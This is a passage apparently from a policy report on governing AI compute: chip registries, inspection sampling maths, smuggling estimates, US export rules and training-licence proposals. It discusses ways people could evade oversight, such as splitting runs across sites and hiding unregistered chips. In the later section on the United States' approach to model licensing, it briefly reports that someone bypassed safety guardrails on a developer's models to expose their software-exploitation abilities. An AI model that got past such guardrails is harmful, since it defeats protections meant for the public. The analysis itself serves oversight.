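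Distributed training, in which a developer splits one run between many sites, makes the chips harder to notice. It does not in itself reduce the number of chips a developer needs, so a rule based on a country's total imports would still apply. But if splitting the run did not reduce efficiency, 33 sites with fewer than 1,000 H100s each could carry out the 10²⁶ FLOP run described above. Every site would fall below the 1,000-chip threshold that Trager and colleagues suggest for licensing data centres. If the sites were in several countries, each country might also import too few chips to count as a large buyer.

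Trager and colleagues foresaw this in 2023 and suggested that regulators consider where chips are and how fast the connections between them are, and that data centres report customers who train frontier models. The November rule already counts data centres that share workloads as one. The 2025 draft treaty makes each state answerable for the part of a research project that takes place on its territory, even when the project spans several countries. A safety regime could apply the same principle to training runs, but its members would have to compare records of chips and customers closely enough to see that 33 small installations belonged to one project.

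## International registries of AI chips

A chip registry would list who owns the chips at each site, which regulators need to know before they can tell that 33 small installations belong to one training run. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) argues that mandatory reports of who holds, transfers and scraps AI chips would be a potent countermeasure to illicit AI development, especially distributed training. Exporters who supply chips conditionally need the same information, because they can't enforce a limit on how many chips a country accumulates without knowing how many it already has.

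The published designs largely agree on what a registry should record, but they differ on who would keep it, who could read it and how to verify its accuracy.

### One chip from factory to scrap

Most designs start the record at the factory, because few factories can make AI chips. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) reported that fewer than two dozen factories worldwide could work at 14 nanometres or below. Inspectors could monitor their production lines and count the wafers, the silicon discs that each carry many chips. Other plants then cut up the wafers and package the chips. Because there are more of these plants, Shavit wants secure transport between steps. If a wafer disappeared on the way, whoever held it last would be responsible.

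Each finished chip needs an identifier that its owner can't easily remove or copy. In a 2023 article for the magazine Asterisk, Avital Balwit, who worked at Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity, proposed using the serial numbers that manufacturers already put on advanced chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) mentions a "physically unclonable function", which uses tiny physical differences between chips as a fingerprint, but describes the cost of adding an identifier without damaging the chip as an open question. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, prefer a cryptographic identifier in the hardware or linked to its built-in software. Anyone can copy a printed number onto another chip, but the copy would fail a challenge that requires the original chip's secret key.

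Nvidia would report the first sale, perhaps to a company that builds servers, and the registry would list that company as the owner. When the server maker sold the machine to a data-centre operator, the registry would list the operator instead. If both sides had to confirm each sale, a seller couldn't claim to have passed on chips that it had kept or sold to someone else. The stricter draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* requires at least 14 days' notice to a central technical body before any transfer, even within one country. For a shipment abroad, both governments would also agree the route and the handover with that body.

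The draft treaty requires the registry to show each installed chip's location, type and serial number, and how it connects to other chips. This applies to any group of chips with more capacity than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Al Ramiah and colleagues would also have the registry record what the owner intends to do with the chips. These records would not identify a customer who rents a chip for a month, so regulators would still need the data centre's customer records.

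Under Shavit's procedure, an inspector would pick a registered chip at random and compare its serial number with the registry to confirm that the owner hasn't secretly resold it. She would then read the chip's activity log and look for signs of physical tampering. The log requires chips with special features, but she could check the serial number of almost any advanced chip in use today. An owner who didn't want inspectors in the building could remove the server's storage drives and send it to a neutral site.

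An owner could cheat by reporting a chip destroyed and continuing to use it. The draft treaty therefore counts broken and surplus chips as working until the technical body certifies their destruction, and it forbids members from destroying chips without oversight.

If an inspector can't find a chip, Belfield and Shavit would both hold the last recorded holder responsible. Belfield expects this to give every company in the supply chain a reason to check its buyers. Al Ramiah and colleagues describe heavier penalties for unregistered or misused chips. Customs officers would seize the chips, and governments could cut the violator off from software updates, cloud services and further exports. A single missing chip would hardly justify such penalties, because chips fail and clerks make mistakes. Shavit reserves a formal investigation for cases where one owner loses a large number of chips, but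 doesn't say how large.

### National, allied and independent registries

A national registry would be the easiest to start. *Evaluating an AI Chip Registration Policy* (2024), by the research group Convergence Analysis, proposed that BIS run one. Nvidia and AMD had more than 95 percent of the market for high-end AI chips, so BIS would need only two or three American companies to register new chips. Tracking the chips after that would be much harder. Convergence Analysis found no precedent for requiring two foreign organisations to tell the US government about a sale between them. The United States could extend the foreign direct product rule and threaten to cut off companies that refused, but allies would probably resent the surveillance.

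*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), is more confident about the law, saying that BIS could use its existing powers to require notice whenever a controlled chip is exported, re-exported or sold to a new owner. Even if CNAS is right, BIS would struggle to check the notices. CNAS put the likely profits from three reported smuggling cases at $140 million and BIS's annual budget for enforcing export controls at $55 million.

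An American registry could work well enough for keeping chips from China. But in a compute safety regime, the other members would have to trust the US government's count of American chips, including those of the most advanced AI developers.

Belfield proposes that the United States and its allies set up the registry together. At a minimum, he writes, they could build it from reports by six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Nvidia and TSMC would account for most production, and the other four are among the largest buyers. The governments would also share some aggregated information about data centres and large cloud-computing jobs on their territory.

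Reports from six companies could give a good estimate of how many chips exist, but could not track all of them. *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of chip smuggling by the research institute Epoch AI, describes a case in which US prosecutors accuse several employees of Supermicro, a server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to a front company that sent them on to China. Because Supermicro is not one of the six, a registry limited to those companies would have recorded the chips leaving Nvidia but nothing after that. Under Belfield's fuller version, resellers also report, so someone would have had to file a false entry to hide the diversion, and inspectors could have checked it.

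Shavit prefers an international consortium of governments, because no single inspectorate can monitor a supply chain that crosses so many borders. Al Ramiah and colleagues, whose larger aim is a system for halting the biggest training runs worldwide, propose a technical body modelled on the IAEA. Chip factories would report to it how many chips they made and where they sent them. Its inspectors would check these reports, sometimes without notice, against factory logs, customs papers and the purchase records of large cloud companies. The body might have no authority over governments. It would publish warnings, and national regulators would decide whether to refuse a licence or seize a shipment.

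Balwit thought a government agency was the most plausible body to run a registry, but she also suggested an industry association or an independent watchdog. An independent non-profit could start work before governments agreed on a treaty, and it could publish the registry by default so researchers and rival governments could check it for errors. However, it could not force companies to report or to admit inspectors.

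A deposit might partly make up for this. Suppose the maker of a $40,000 chip paid 5 percent of the price ($2,000) into a fund, and the registry returned the money over five years to whoever was the registered owner at the time. An honest owner would have a small reason to keep the entry up to date. A smuggler would probably ignore the deposit. Epoch AI notes that smuggled hardware can resell for one and a half to two times its original price, which would be a gain of at least $20,000 on this chip. The registry could still use unclaimed instalments to decide which owners to call first.

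Balwit's design is the most closely connected to conditional supply. She argues that a list of owners achieves little unless the chips stay in countries that enforce the rules on AI, so she would use export controls to keep them there. In 2023 she thought the United States could arrange this almost alone, because Taiwan and the Netherlands depended so heavily on the American part of the supply chain that they would almost certainly cooperate. The Dutch response to the MATCH Act makes that cooperation less certain. She preferred light rules that covered only the few largest projects and that other countries might choose to enforce themselves.

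Who keeps the registry also affects who can read it. A government could keep it secret, members of a regime could share it among themselves, or an independent body could publish it online. Under nuclear safeguards, each state keeps accounts of its own nuclear material and reports them to the IAEA, which checks them. A similar system for chips would let a central body see every entry while other governments saw only national totals.

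Even knowing only the total number of chips each country has could be useful to rivals. Sastry and colleagues recall the "missile gap" of the Cold War, when mistaken estimates of Soviet missiles created political pressure in the United States to build more. An accurate count of chips could prevent a similar mistake. But a government that learned from the count that it was behind could also decide to buy more chips.

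### How many chips to inspect

Belfield thinks inspectors don't need to see every chip, because a data centre capable of a frontier training run holds so many chips that random audits would probably reveal a diversion. A simple calculation supports this view, within limits.

Take the run of 10²⁶ FLOP described earlier, which occupies about 32,000 H100s for 90 days at 40 percent of their peak speed. Suppose that a registry lists one million chips and that 32,000 of them are not where it says they are. The probability that n random checks find at least one missing chip is

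1 − (1 − 0.032)ⁿ.

With 22 checks this is about 51 percent. With 100 checks it is about 96 percent, and with 142 it reaches 99 percent.

The chance of detecting a theft depends more on the share of chips missing than on their number, so the same theft is harder to find in a larger registry. According to Epoch AI, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs, the AI chips it supplies for Google, in the third quarter of 2026 alone. A registry of one million chips might cover one large company, but not the whole world. In a registry of ten million, 32,000 missing chips would make up only 0.32 percent, and 100 checks would have only a 27 percent chance of finding one. Inspectors would need about 1,000 checks to restore the original 96 percent chance, which is still manageable.

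The formula assumes that inspectors choose each chip independently from the whole list. In practice they would save on travel by checking several chips at each site. Suppose the million chips are in 100 data centres of 10,000 each, and all the missing ones belong to four of those centres. A team that visits five centres at random and checks 20 chips in each has also made 100 checks, but it has only a 19 percent chance of visiting at least one of the four. Inspectors would do better to visit more sites and check fewer chips at each.

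It also assumes that every wrong entry is a sign of cheating. If 1 percent of entries are wrong for innocent reasons, such as a technician swapping a faulty board, 100 checks will find at least one error 63 percent of the time even when nobody has diverted anything. Diverted chips would raise the expected number of errors from one to about four. A sample of 1,000 would separate the two cases much better, with about 10 errors expected without diversion and 42 with it.

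An owner who copied a chip's identifier onto a cheaper device, or moved the same chips from site to site ahead of the inspectors, could pass every check. Several designs therefore require more than a printed serial number.

The calculation doesn't apply to chips that were never registered, because inspectors choose which chips to check from the registry. If the secret cluster consisted of 30,000 unregistered chips and 2,000 diverted ones, the chance that inspectors would discover that a chip was missing in 100 checks would fall from 96 to 18 percent. Even if they did, they might mistake it for a minor theft.

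Sastry and colleagues call unregistered new chips "ghost chips", by analogy with home-made guns that have no serial number. They doubt that anyone could build a secret factory close to the leading edge. They also consider it unlikely that a known factory would report fewer chips than it made. Inspectors could detect underreporting by fitting counters to the machines or looking for undeclared purchases of materials. Chips from Chinese factories are a more likely gap in the registry, since Beijing would have to agree to register them.

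Inspectors also need to know whether an owner has used properly registered chips for a forbidden training run. Shavit has a calculation for this too. His chips would save a snapshot of part of the model at random moments, on average once every ten days, and a single snapshot from late in a forbidden run would expose the owner. Let k be the share of the owner's chips that the run uses, and w the probability that one of those chips has saved a snapshot during the monitoring period. If the run lasts as long as the monitoring period, the number of checks needed to catch it with probability p is

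n = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − kw).

For a stock of ten million H100s, a 30-day run of 1.27 × 10²⁶ FLOP would use about 0.49 percent of the chips. With w at 95 percent, inspectors would need to check about 490 chips a month, or 6,000 a year, for a 90 percent chance of catching the run. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP on chips three times as fast would use a much smaller share and require about 232,000 checks a year. Shavit assumes that one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, so this would take 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 active inspectors the IAEA had in 2021.

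The staffing figure is plausible, but it depends on chips having a logging system that nobody can secretly disable. The method also guarantees detection only for runs that reach at least twice the permitted size, since a snapshot taken before a run passes the limit is not evidence of a violation. Several owners could also each lend a few chips to one run, so an audit of any one owner would find little. Shavit proposes sampling from all owners as if they were one, which requires more inspections and works best for the largest runs.

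### How many chips have already disappeared

Belfield's view that smuggling is small in scale is hard to reconcile with estimates published in 2025 and 2026. Extrapolating from known cases, CNAS estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024, though it thought the true figure could be anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

In April 2026 Epoch AI estimated that smugglers had brought computing power equal to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The number of chips was lower, about 466,000, because many were newer models faster than the H100. The median estimate would be about 3 percent of the world's AI computing power and roughly a third of China's.

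Epoch AI reached this figure in two ways. One estimate started from indictments and press reports of chip smuggling, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases, which gave about 530,000 H100-equivalents. The other multiplied the number of sellers in China by the amounts they handled, which gave about 700,000. The agreement is encouraging, but neither method can establish how much smuggling goes undetected. For the first estimate, Epoch AI assumed that investigators and journalists had detected between 10 and 80 percent of smuggling, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. The public allegations alone total almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and most of those allegations remain unproven in court.

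Even 290,000 H100s could carry out nine runs like the one in the example at once, and the median figure would be enough for about 20. No single developer is likely to control them all. Chinese sellers have told reporters about many orders of a few hundred chips and some in the thousands. Still, large-scale smuggling has already happened, though *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* treats the need for it, or for secret fabrication, as an obstacle to using untracked chips. There was no registry at the time, and one could have flagged some of the known cases early.

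Epoch AI cites reporting that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors since 2023, while Nvidia counted about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The difference of about 50,000 doesn't prove smuggling, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that there was none. With a registry, an inspector could have asked Megaspeed for the location of each processor by serial number.

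Trade statistics show a similar mismatch. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, though customs figures can also disagree for innocent reasons. These figures did not appear in an analysis until September 2026. A registry that required both buyer and seller to report each sale could reveal a mismatch within weeks.

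A registry would be less useful once a chip was inside China. C4ADS (2026), a group that investigates illicit trade, identified three routes by which restricted Nvidia chips probably reach Chinese users, including direct acquisition by universities and research institutions. Inspectors could use the registry to identify such a chip's last legal owner, but they couldn't enter a Chinese laboratory to look for it. This is one argument for chips that report their own location. According to Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), the Chip Security Act would require companies to verify that AI chips remain in authorised places.

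### Trade secrets and older chips

Companies may object that a registry would expose their plans. A rival who saw 100,000 new chips arrive at one site could guess when the next large model would follow. Inspections could also reveal how a developer trains its models.

Belfield replies that inspectors could visit only the largest clusters and examine randomly chosen racks to see whether anyone had tampered with the monitoring equipment. Shavit suggests a neutral inspection site, which would keep inspectors out of the data centre altogether. These precautions do more to protect companies' models than their business plans, because somebody at the registry must still know how many chips each company has and where they are. Limiting access to that information would reduce the risk of a leak but also leave fewer outsiders able to spot a false entry.

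Few governments would tell a foreign inspector which chips their intelligence services own, and a list of locations would help a saboteur. If a regime exempted military chips, the registry could at least record how many had gone to exempt owners, so that other members knew the size of the gap in its coverage. Sastry and colleagues worry that corrupt or oppressive officials could misuse the registry. They suggest covering only certain chips or large quantities, where individuals have little privacy at stake, and point out that US businesses already have to report cash payments of more than $10,000.

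Older chips are a harder problem. Shavit noted in 2023 that manufacturers had already sold hundreds of thousands of chips, many without the security features his system needs, and that governments might be unable to find them. He expected these chips to matter less as hardware improved. Epoch AI's sales data support this expectation, showing that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the total computing power of the world's AI chips grew at that rate and nobody retired any chips, those sold before a registry opened would provide 40 percent of the total after one year and about 6 percent after three.

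But even a small part of the old stock would matter. If 660,000 H100-equivalents are 3 percent of the world's stock, the whole stock at the end of 2025 was about 22 million. One percent of that, or 220,000, could carry out almost seven runs of 10²⁶ FLOP at once. Shavit's reply, like Belfield's argument about stockpiles, therefore holds for competition at the frontier but not for a single dangerous capability.

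A registry could also cover older chips. Data-centre operators hold most of them and could report the serial numbers from their inventories. The draft treaty requires members to declare every cluster above its 16-chip limit, regardless of when the owner bought the hardware. Belfield wants participating states to track their newest chips, and suppliers could refuse new deliveries to a state until it had also accounted for its earlier purchases. Smuggled chips would probably still stay hidden, because without an amnesty, registering one would amount to a confession.

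## Licences for large amounts of compute

A registry shows officials who holds AI chips, but it gives them no power to stop anyone from buying or using the chips. Compute licences would give officials that power, and the three kinds (for imports, data centres and training runs) serve different purposes.

Under export law, an official reviews a shipment, its destination and its buyer, and decides whether to approve it before the chips leave the supplier. A data-centre licence would put continuing duties on the operator, such as guarding the building and reporting very large jobs. A training licence would cover the model itself. Most safety designs depend on a training licence, because the same 30,000 chips can forecast the weather, recommend videos or train a system that helps people attack a power grid, and the shipping papers look the same in each case.

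Import limits and training thresholds also use different units. Export rules count total processing performance, which is a speed, while training thresholds are amounts of FLOP. The link between them is time. If a company runs N chips for a time t, each with a peak speed r, and achieves a fraction u of that speed, it performs

C = N × r × u × t.

An import limit caps the total computing speed of a company's chips, but not how long the company can run them. A company with half as many chips can train the same model by running them for twice as long, so the limit can slow a large training run without preventing it.

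### The Diffusion Rule

The Diffusion Rule of January 2025 is still the most detailed official model of a compute licence. It would have required exporters to get a licence to send advanced AI chips to any country, with exemptions and limits that depended on where the buyer was based (AGORA, *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, 2025).

Eighteen allies, including Japan, the Netherlands, Taiwan and Germany, formed the top tier, and companies from those countries could install unlimited numbers of chips there. Licence applications for China, Russia and other countries under a US arms embargo faced a presumption of denial. All other countries were in the middle tier, which CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* describes as an eclectic group that included India, Israel, Switzerland and Yemen.

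A middle-tier company could buy about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence. For larger orders, BIS would normally approve licences until the company's country had received 790 million units of processing performance, or about 50,000 H100s, over the three years to the end of 2027, and would refuse them after that. A government that gave Washington satisfactory assurances could get up to double the national limit.

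The largest buyers could apply to become "national validated end users", which BIS would approve in advance for data centres in one country. Each had a limit separate from the national one. This limit rose from 633 million units in early 2025 to 5,064 million in 2027, or about 320,000 H100s. Companies from top-tier countries could apply for a universal version that covered many countries. They had to keep at least 75 percent of their AI computing power in top-tier countries and could put no more than 7 percent in any one country outside that tier. American companies also had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States.

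Most of the conditions for validated end users were about diversion. A company had to be free of ties to the military and intelligence bodies that US export law restricts, and it had to remove advanced Chinese chips and networking equipment from its supply chain. It had to report twice a year how many chips it had at each facility, keep records for five years, and let BIS audit them. Applicants for national status had to explain how they could prove the chips had not left the country, for example by timing signals sent to secure servers nearby.

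Other conditions dealt with theft. The data centre had to meet a demanding US government standard for cloud security, and an outside assessor had to certify this every year. The server area could have no windows. Guards had to patrol it around the clock, unless the company had an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response time. The company had to store the weights of the most advanced closed models on dedicated machines and limit how fast data could leave them, so that an intruder could not copy the weights unnoticed.

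Two further conditions came closer to regulating AI itself. A validated end user needed permission from BIS to train a closed model above 10²⁶ FLOP outside the top tier, or for a customer based outside it. It also had to make sure that nobody used its chips for human rights abuses such as arbitrary surveillance. The training condition depended on location, not on what the model could do, so a company in France could have trained the same model without testing it. The human rights condition covered how the chips were used. Neither condition required developers to show that a model was free of dangerous capabilities or that its operators could control it.

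According to CSIS, the rule aimed to keep middle-tier countries at least a generation behind the frontier, which it set at 10²⁶ FLOP. The national limit could not have done this alone, because 50,000 H100s in one cluster, running at 40 percent of their peak speed, would perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about 58 days. The explicit training ban applied only to validated end users. A company that bought chips under an ordinary licence would mainly have faced restrictions on transferring the finished weights, unless BIS wrote a training limit into the licence.

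### Why the middle tier objected

Governments in the middle tier disliked the rule from the start, and *Sovereign by necessity* records strong criticism from allies among them. CSIS thought that Poland and the Baltic states, which had backed American security policy since Russia's invasion of Ukraine, would feel bitterly slighted. It suspected that Washington had unofficially picked top-tier countries whose export controls and enforcement matched its own. But the regulation only listed those countries and set no criteria for others to join them.

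CSIS expected Malaysia to lose the most. The research firm SemiAnalysis had forecast that the country's data centres would grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3.5 gigawatts in 2027, which would have made it the third-largest host in the world. The American company Oracle had planned to invest $6.5 billion there and would probably have exceeded the 7 percent limit.

CSIS also warned that, over time, middle-tier countries might join together to build a more modest set of AI technologies that Washington did not control. They might also turn to open models, because the rule exempted published weights. China publishes many of the best open models, so a rule meant to preserve an American lead could have pushed other countries towards Chinese technology.

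The limit of 50,000 H100s would allow a country the same computing power even as chips improved, which weakens one of CSIS's complaints. CSIS calculated that the limit amounted to only about 13,200 of Nvidia's later GB300s, and to some 6,400 of the chips it expected by 2027. Under the rule's own measure, 13,200 GB300s have the same processing performance as 50,000 H100s. The country's share of the world's computing power would still shrink. If the world total grew 2.5-fold a year, that share would fall to about a sixth of its original level after two years. This would matter a good deal to a country that hopes to compete in AI, but very little to one that wants to use AI in hospitals and tax offices.

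CSIS, a critic of the rule, reports two arguments in its defence. Defenders said that the limits affected only a handful of countries, since more than 75 percent of AI data-centre capacity was already in the United States and the top tier. They could also argue that, if very powerful AI was only two or three years away, preventing its spread was worth offending the middle tier. In its guidance, BIS (2025) described the rule's purpose more gently, as cultivating "secure ecosystems for the responsible diffusion and use of AI".

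CSIS replied that telling countries they were unlikely to win is different from forbidding them to try. That is persuasive as a point about politics, but later events favour the defenders on diversion. CSIS itself noted that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was expected to lease 628 megawatts of Malaysian capacity by 2027. Megaspeed, the Singapore company whose missing processors a registry might have traced, supplied Chinese companies from data centres, including some in Malaysia, according to Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech*.

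The middle tier's strongest grievance would have been just as serious in a compute safety regime. A company could meet every security condition and still not gain the right to train a frontier model at home, so complying would not have given an ambitious country what it most wanted.

BIS abandoned the rule before exporters had to comply with most of it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) reports that the agency promised a replacement and told its officers not to enforce the requirements due to start on 15 May 2025.

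### The draft of March 2026 and the law today

A possible replacement appeared ten months later. The Commerce Department had drafted a rule that scaled its demands to the size of the order, as Alper and Nellis reported for Reuters on 5 March 2026:

- Even installations of fewer than 1,000 chips could need a licence. To be exempt, the exporter would have to monitor the chips and the buyer would have to run software that prevented them from joining a larger cluster.
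- A company that wanted up to 100,000 chips would need its government to give assurances to the US government.
- Installations of up to 200,000 could also require visits by US export control officials.
- For 200,000 or more, the United States was considering whether to make the buyer's country invest in American AI data centres or give security guarantees.

Under this draft, close allies would have lost the exemption they had in the Diffusion Rule. Saif Khan, a former Biden administration official now at the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, told Reuters that such a rule could help stop diversion. He also thought its global reach suggested the administration wanted leverage over allies. The Commerce Department confirmed it was debating new rules and said they would follow its agreements with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which had both agreed to invest in the United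 States.

The monitoring, official visits and government assurances were ways to track the chips. The investment condition had a different purpose, and a country could meet it with money, without regulating its AI developers any further. None of the reported conditions required a safety test, and the draft did not cover model weights. The software for small buyers would have limited training in practice, because a large training run needs many linked chips, but it applied to the orders that mattered least.

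The department withdrew the draft on 13 March. A US official told Freifeld of Reuters that it "was always a draft and remains a draft". Three days later the department invited American companies to propose complete packages of AI technology for export. Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) interprets these two steps as one strategy, in which Washington reviews chip sales more strictly while promoting American infrastructure and security standards abroad.

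The November 2026 rule is narrower than either scheme. According to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026), exporters already needed licences to send advanced AI chips to about 40 countries before BIS added five high-risk countries. Elsewhere, only sales that serve companies from China or other embargoed countries need a licence. According to Holland & Knight, the rule also abolished validated end user status for data centres and the controls on model weights.

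Singapore's reaction resembled the earlier complaints. The Straits Times' *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* reported that the country's ministries were exploring ways to secure "trusted access for Singapore companies". The newspaper expects a two-tier market there, in which local operators must wait for licences while Amazon, Microsoft and Google are exempt.

The United States has come closer to requiring a safety licence for finished models than for chips. *Sovereign by necessity* cites reports that the Commerce Department sent its June 2026 letter to Anthropic after someone bypassed the safety guardrails on the company's models, exposing their full ability to find and exploit software flaws. An executive order that month created a standing process for the government to review frontier models before release. A chip supplier could make a similar review a condition of sale,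 but the department published no criteria for the letter, so a foreign developer would not have known what standard to meet.

### Permission to train

The treaty that Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil drafted in 2023 would set limits on training runs and would not require import licences. Members would ban all AI systems, civilian or military, trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers who used between 10²¹ and 10²⁴ FLOP would have to show that they followed national safety rules. Examples in the draft include information security, estimates of the probability of an accident, predictions of dangerous capabilities and outside audits.

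These limits are very low. About 325 H100s could reach the upper limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in three months, and one server with eight H100s could reach the lower limit of 10²¹ in less than four days. Training GPT-4 took roughly 20 times the upper limit. Since the ban covers possession and use as well as development, members would have had to shut down GPT-4 when millions of people already used it. The lower limit would have brought many university laboratories under the safety rules.

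The draft also defines FLOP as 32-bit operations, although developers now do most of their training with 16 bits or fewer. Read literally, the limits would exclude much of the computing they are meant to cover, so negotiators would need to agree on how to convert between precisions.

Miotti and Wasil's proposed treaty leaves most of the enforcement for later. Members would report their large concentrations of hardware and promise to negotiate over inspections and an international agency. The treaty would take effect 60 days after a second state ratified it, and a member could leave with six months' notice. It has no clause that withholds chips from countries that refuse to join, so two members could stop their own developers while the work moved to other countries. An export rule like Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement could fill this gap.

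*A Narrow Path*, a plan that Miotti and three co-authors published in 2024, makes more use of licences. A developer would need one licence to train a model above a compute threshold and another to put an approved model to a new use. The operator of a large data centre would also need a licence. Before training, the developer would tell the national regulator what it planned to do, what capabilities it expected and how it would shut the system down if something went wrong. The regulator could change the plan or refuse it, and the developer would report back before releasing the model.

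This is the closest of these schemes to what a compute safety regime needs, because the regulator bases its decision on the model and can act before the model exists. It is also the most demanding for the regulator. Developers can't reliably predict what a much larger model will be able to do, and a regulator with fewer staff and less data is unlikely to do better. Testing after training is therefore more reliable, but by then somebody could already steal the weights, so the Diffusion Rule's conditions on theft would suit a training licence well.

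### Checks on rented computing

Rules for chip importers and data centre owners would miss a company that only rents chips. To deal with this, Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed in 2023 that the US government make cloud companies follow know-your-customer rules, like those that require banks to find out who is behind an account. The rules would apply only to customers who rented enough computing power to develop a frontier model. Cloud companies would check these customers' identities, keep records, and report high-risk customers to the government.

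Egan and Heim point out that a cloud company can limit exactly how much computing a customer gets and suspend access at any time. An exporter can do neither once the chips have shipped. Cloud companies already measure usage because they charge for it.

The Diffusion Rule included a small step in this direction. BIS advised cloud companies to ask customers from outside the top tier whether they planned to export the weights of any advanced closed model the companies helped them train. The November 2026 rule goes much further. Holland & Knight explain that exporters may have to look beyond the data centre's direct customer, since the rule also covers a customer from an unrestricted country that trains models for a Chinese company. Checking this means asking what the customer is training and for whom, which a safety regulator would also want to know.

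BIS also claims that the law already required a licence where a Chinese company had remote use of more than half of a data centre's computing power. It advises companies that read the law differently to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls the agency's claims about earlier deployments contestable. If BIS prevails, operators will have a strong reason to know their largest customers well.

Egan and Heim's checks would depend only on how much compute a customer uses, so they would also apply to the American developers that the November rule does not cover.

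Know-your-customer rules also miss companies that own their data centres, as several leading developers do. A customer who rents from five providers might stay below the threshold at each one, unless the government combines the providers' reports.

### An order for 250,000 chips

Suppose a company in a middle-tier country orders 250,000 AI chips for a data centre in that country, for delivery at the end of 2026. The table shows what the company would have to do under each scheme, treating the abandoned ones as if they were in force.

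| Scheme | What the company must show | Who decides | Safety test for its models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Rule | Secure sites, safeguards against diversion, no prohibited ties | Four US departments | None |
| March 2026 draft | Investment or security guarantees from its government | US government | None reported |
| US law in December 2026 | Grounds for a licence if its country is listed; elsewhere, that it does not serve Chinese companies above the threshold | BIS | None |
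| Miotti and Wasil's treaty | Nothing to import; safeguards to train above 10²¹ FLOP; no training above 10²⁴ | Its own government | Yes, under national rules |
| *A Narrow Path* | Customer checks to run the site; expected capabilities and safety measures to train | National regulator | Yes |
| Egan and Heim's scheme | Its identity, if it rents the chips instead | Cloud company and US government | None |

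Under the Diffusion Rule, the answer would depend on the chip model. The order is five times the national limit for H100s, so the company would have to become a national validated end user. Its limit would then be about 220,000 H100s in the third quarter of 2026 and 270,000 in the fourth, so the order would just fit. CSIS notes that approval would require agreement from the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy. The rule also makes national status depend on an arrangement between the two governments, so the company could lose that status if either government ended the arrangement.

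If the company had wanted GB300s, its 250,000 chips would have equalled nearly 950,000 H100s. Even in 2027, the limit would have allowed only about 84,400 GB300s, a third of the order. But the limit applied to each company in each country, so by 2027 the company could have spread the whole order over three middle-tier countries if BIS approved it in all three. An American cloud company could also have installed the chips and rented them out, but to stay within 7 percent it would have needed about 3.6 million similar chips worldwide.

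The March draft reportedly counted chips without regard to their speed, so an order for 250,000 H100s would have faced the same requirements as an order for 250,000 GB300s, which have almost four times the processing performance.

Once the H100s were running, the company could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in less than 12 days. It would pass the upper limit in Miotti and Wasil's treaty in under three hours. The Diffusion Rule would have required BIS permission for the longer run, but BIS would have had to learn of it from the company's records or an audit. Under current law, a company with no Chinese customers could train the model legally and release it untested, unless its own government objected.

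### How compute thresholds age

A threshold in FLOP stands in for something regulators can't measure in advance, the danger of a model that nobody has trained yet. To keep catching models of the same ability as training grows more efficient, a regulator would have to lower an initial threshold T₀ to

T = T₀ / gᵗ

after t years, where g is the yearly gain in efficiency. With g at 3, the illustrative rate used earlier for conditional supply, a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would have to fall to about 3.7 × 10²⁴ after three years.

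Miotti and Wasil acknowledge in their draft that dangerous systems will need less computing over time, and they would have members meet at least once a year to review the ban. Yearly meetings may still be too slow. If members set the right threshold in January, by December a developer just below it could train a model that would have needed nearly three times as much computing at the start of the year.

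Lowering the threshold can keep a fixed capability rare for several years, which gives time to prepare defences, but it can't do so indefinitely. At the same rate, a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would fall within about three and a half years to a level that one server with eight H100s could reach in three months. A limit of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about seven and a half years. Faster chips would shorten both periods. Once the limit fell that low, regulators would have to inspect ordinary offices or accept that developers could build such models without permission.

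The Diffusion Rule's effective threshold would have moved in the opposite direction, rising above 10²⁶ as open models improved. BIS would not have controlled a closed model trained with less computing than it took to match the best published model on common benchmarks. This makes sense for a rule against the spread of secrets, since there is little point in guarding a model when anyone can download an equally good one. A safety regulator would find it perverse, because publishing one dangerous model would remove the controls on others like it.

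Counting only the original training run creates another gap. The Diffusion Rule let validated end users fine-tune an advanced closed model (train it further for particular tasks) using up to 25 percent of the compute used to train the original. For a model trained with 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the allowance would have been 10²⁶ FLOP, equal to the threshold for a new model. A company could have added dangerous skills to a model in a middle-tier country without starting a prohibited training run.

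Egan and Heim want a compute threshold that officials can adjust as the technology changes, and Miotti and Wasil's draft would let states add other tests, such as benchmark scores or checks for specific dangerous capabilities. A sensible licensing system would probably use both, requiring developers to apply for a licence above a compute threshold and to pass tests before releasing a model. The threshold would need to be low enough to catch models that might fail the tests. Regulators could adjust it according to how often models just below it are dangerous, which they would have to measure by testing some of those models, including ones whose developers had never needed a licence.

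## Chips with built-in limits and reporting

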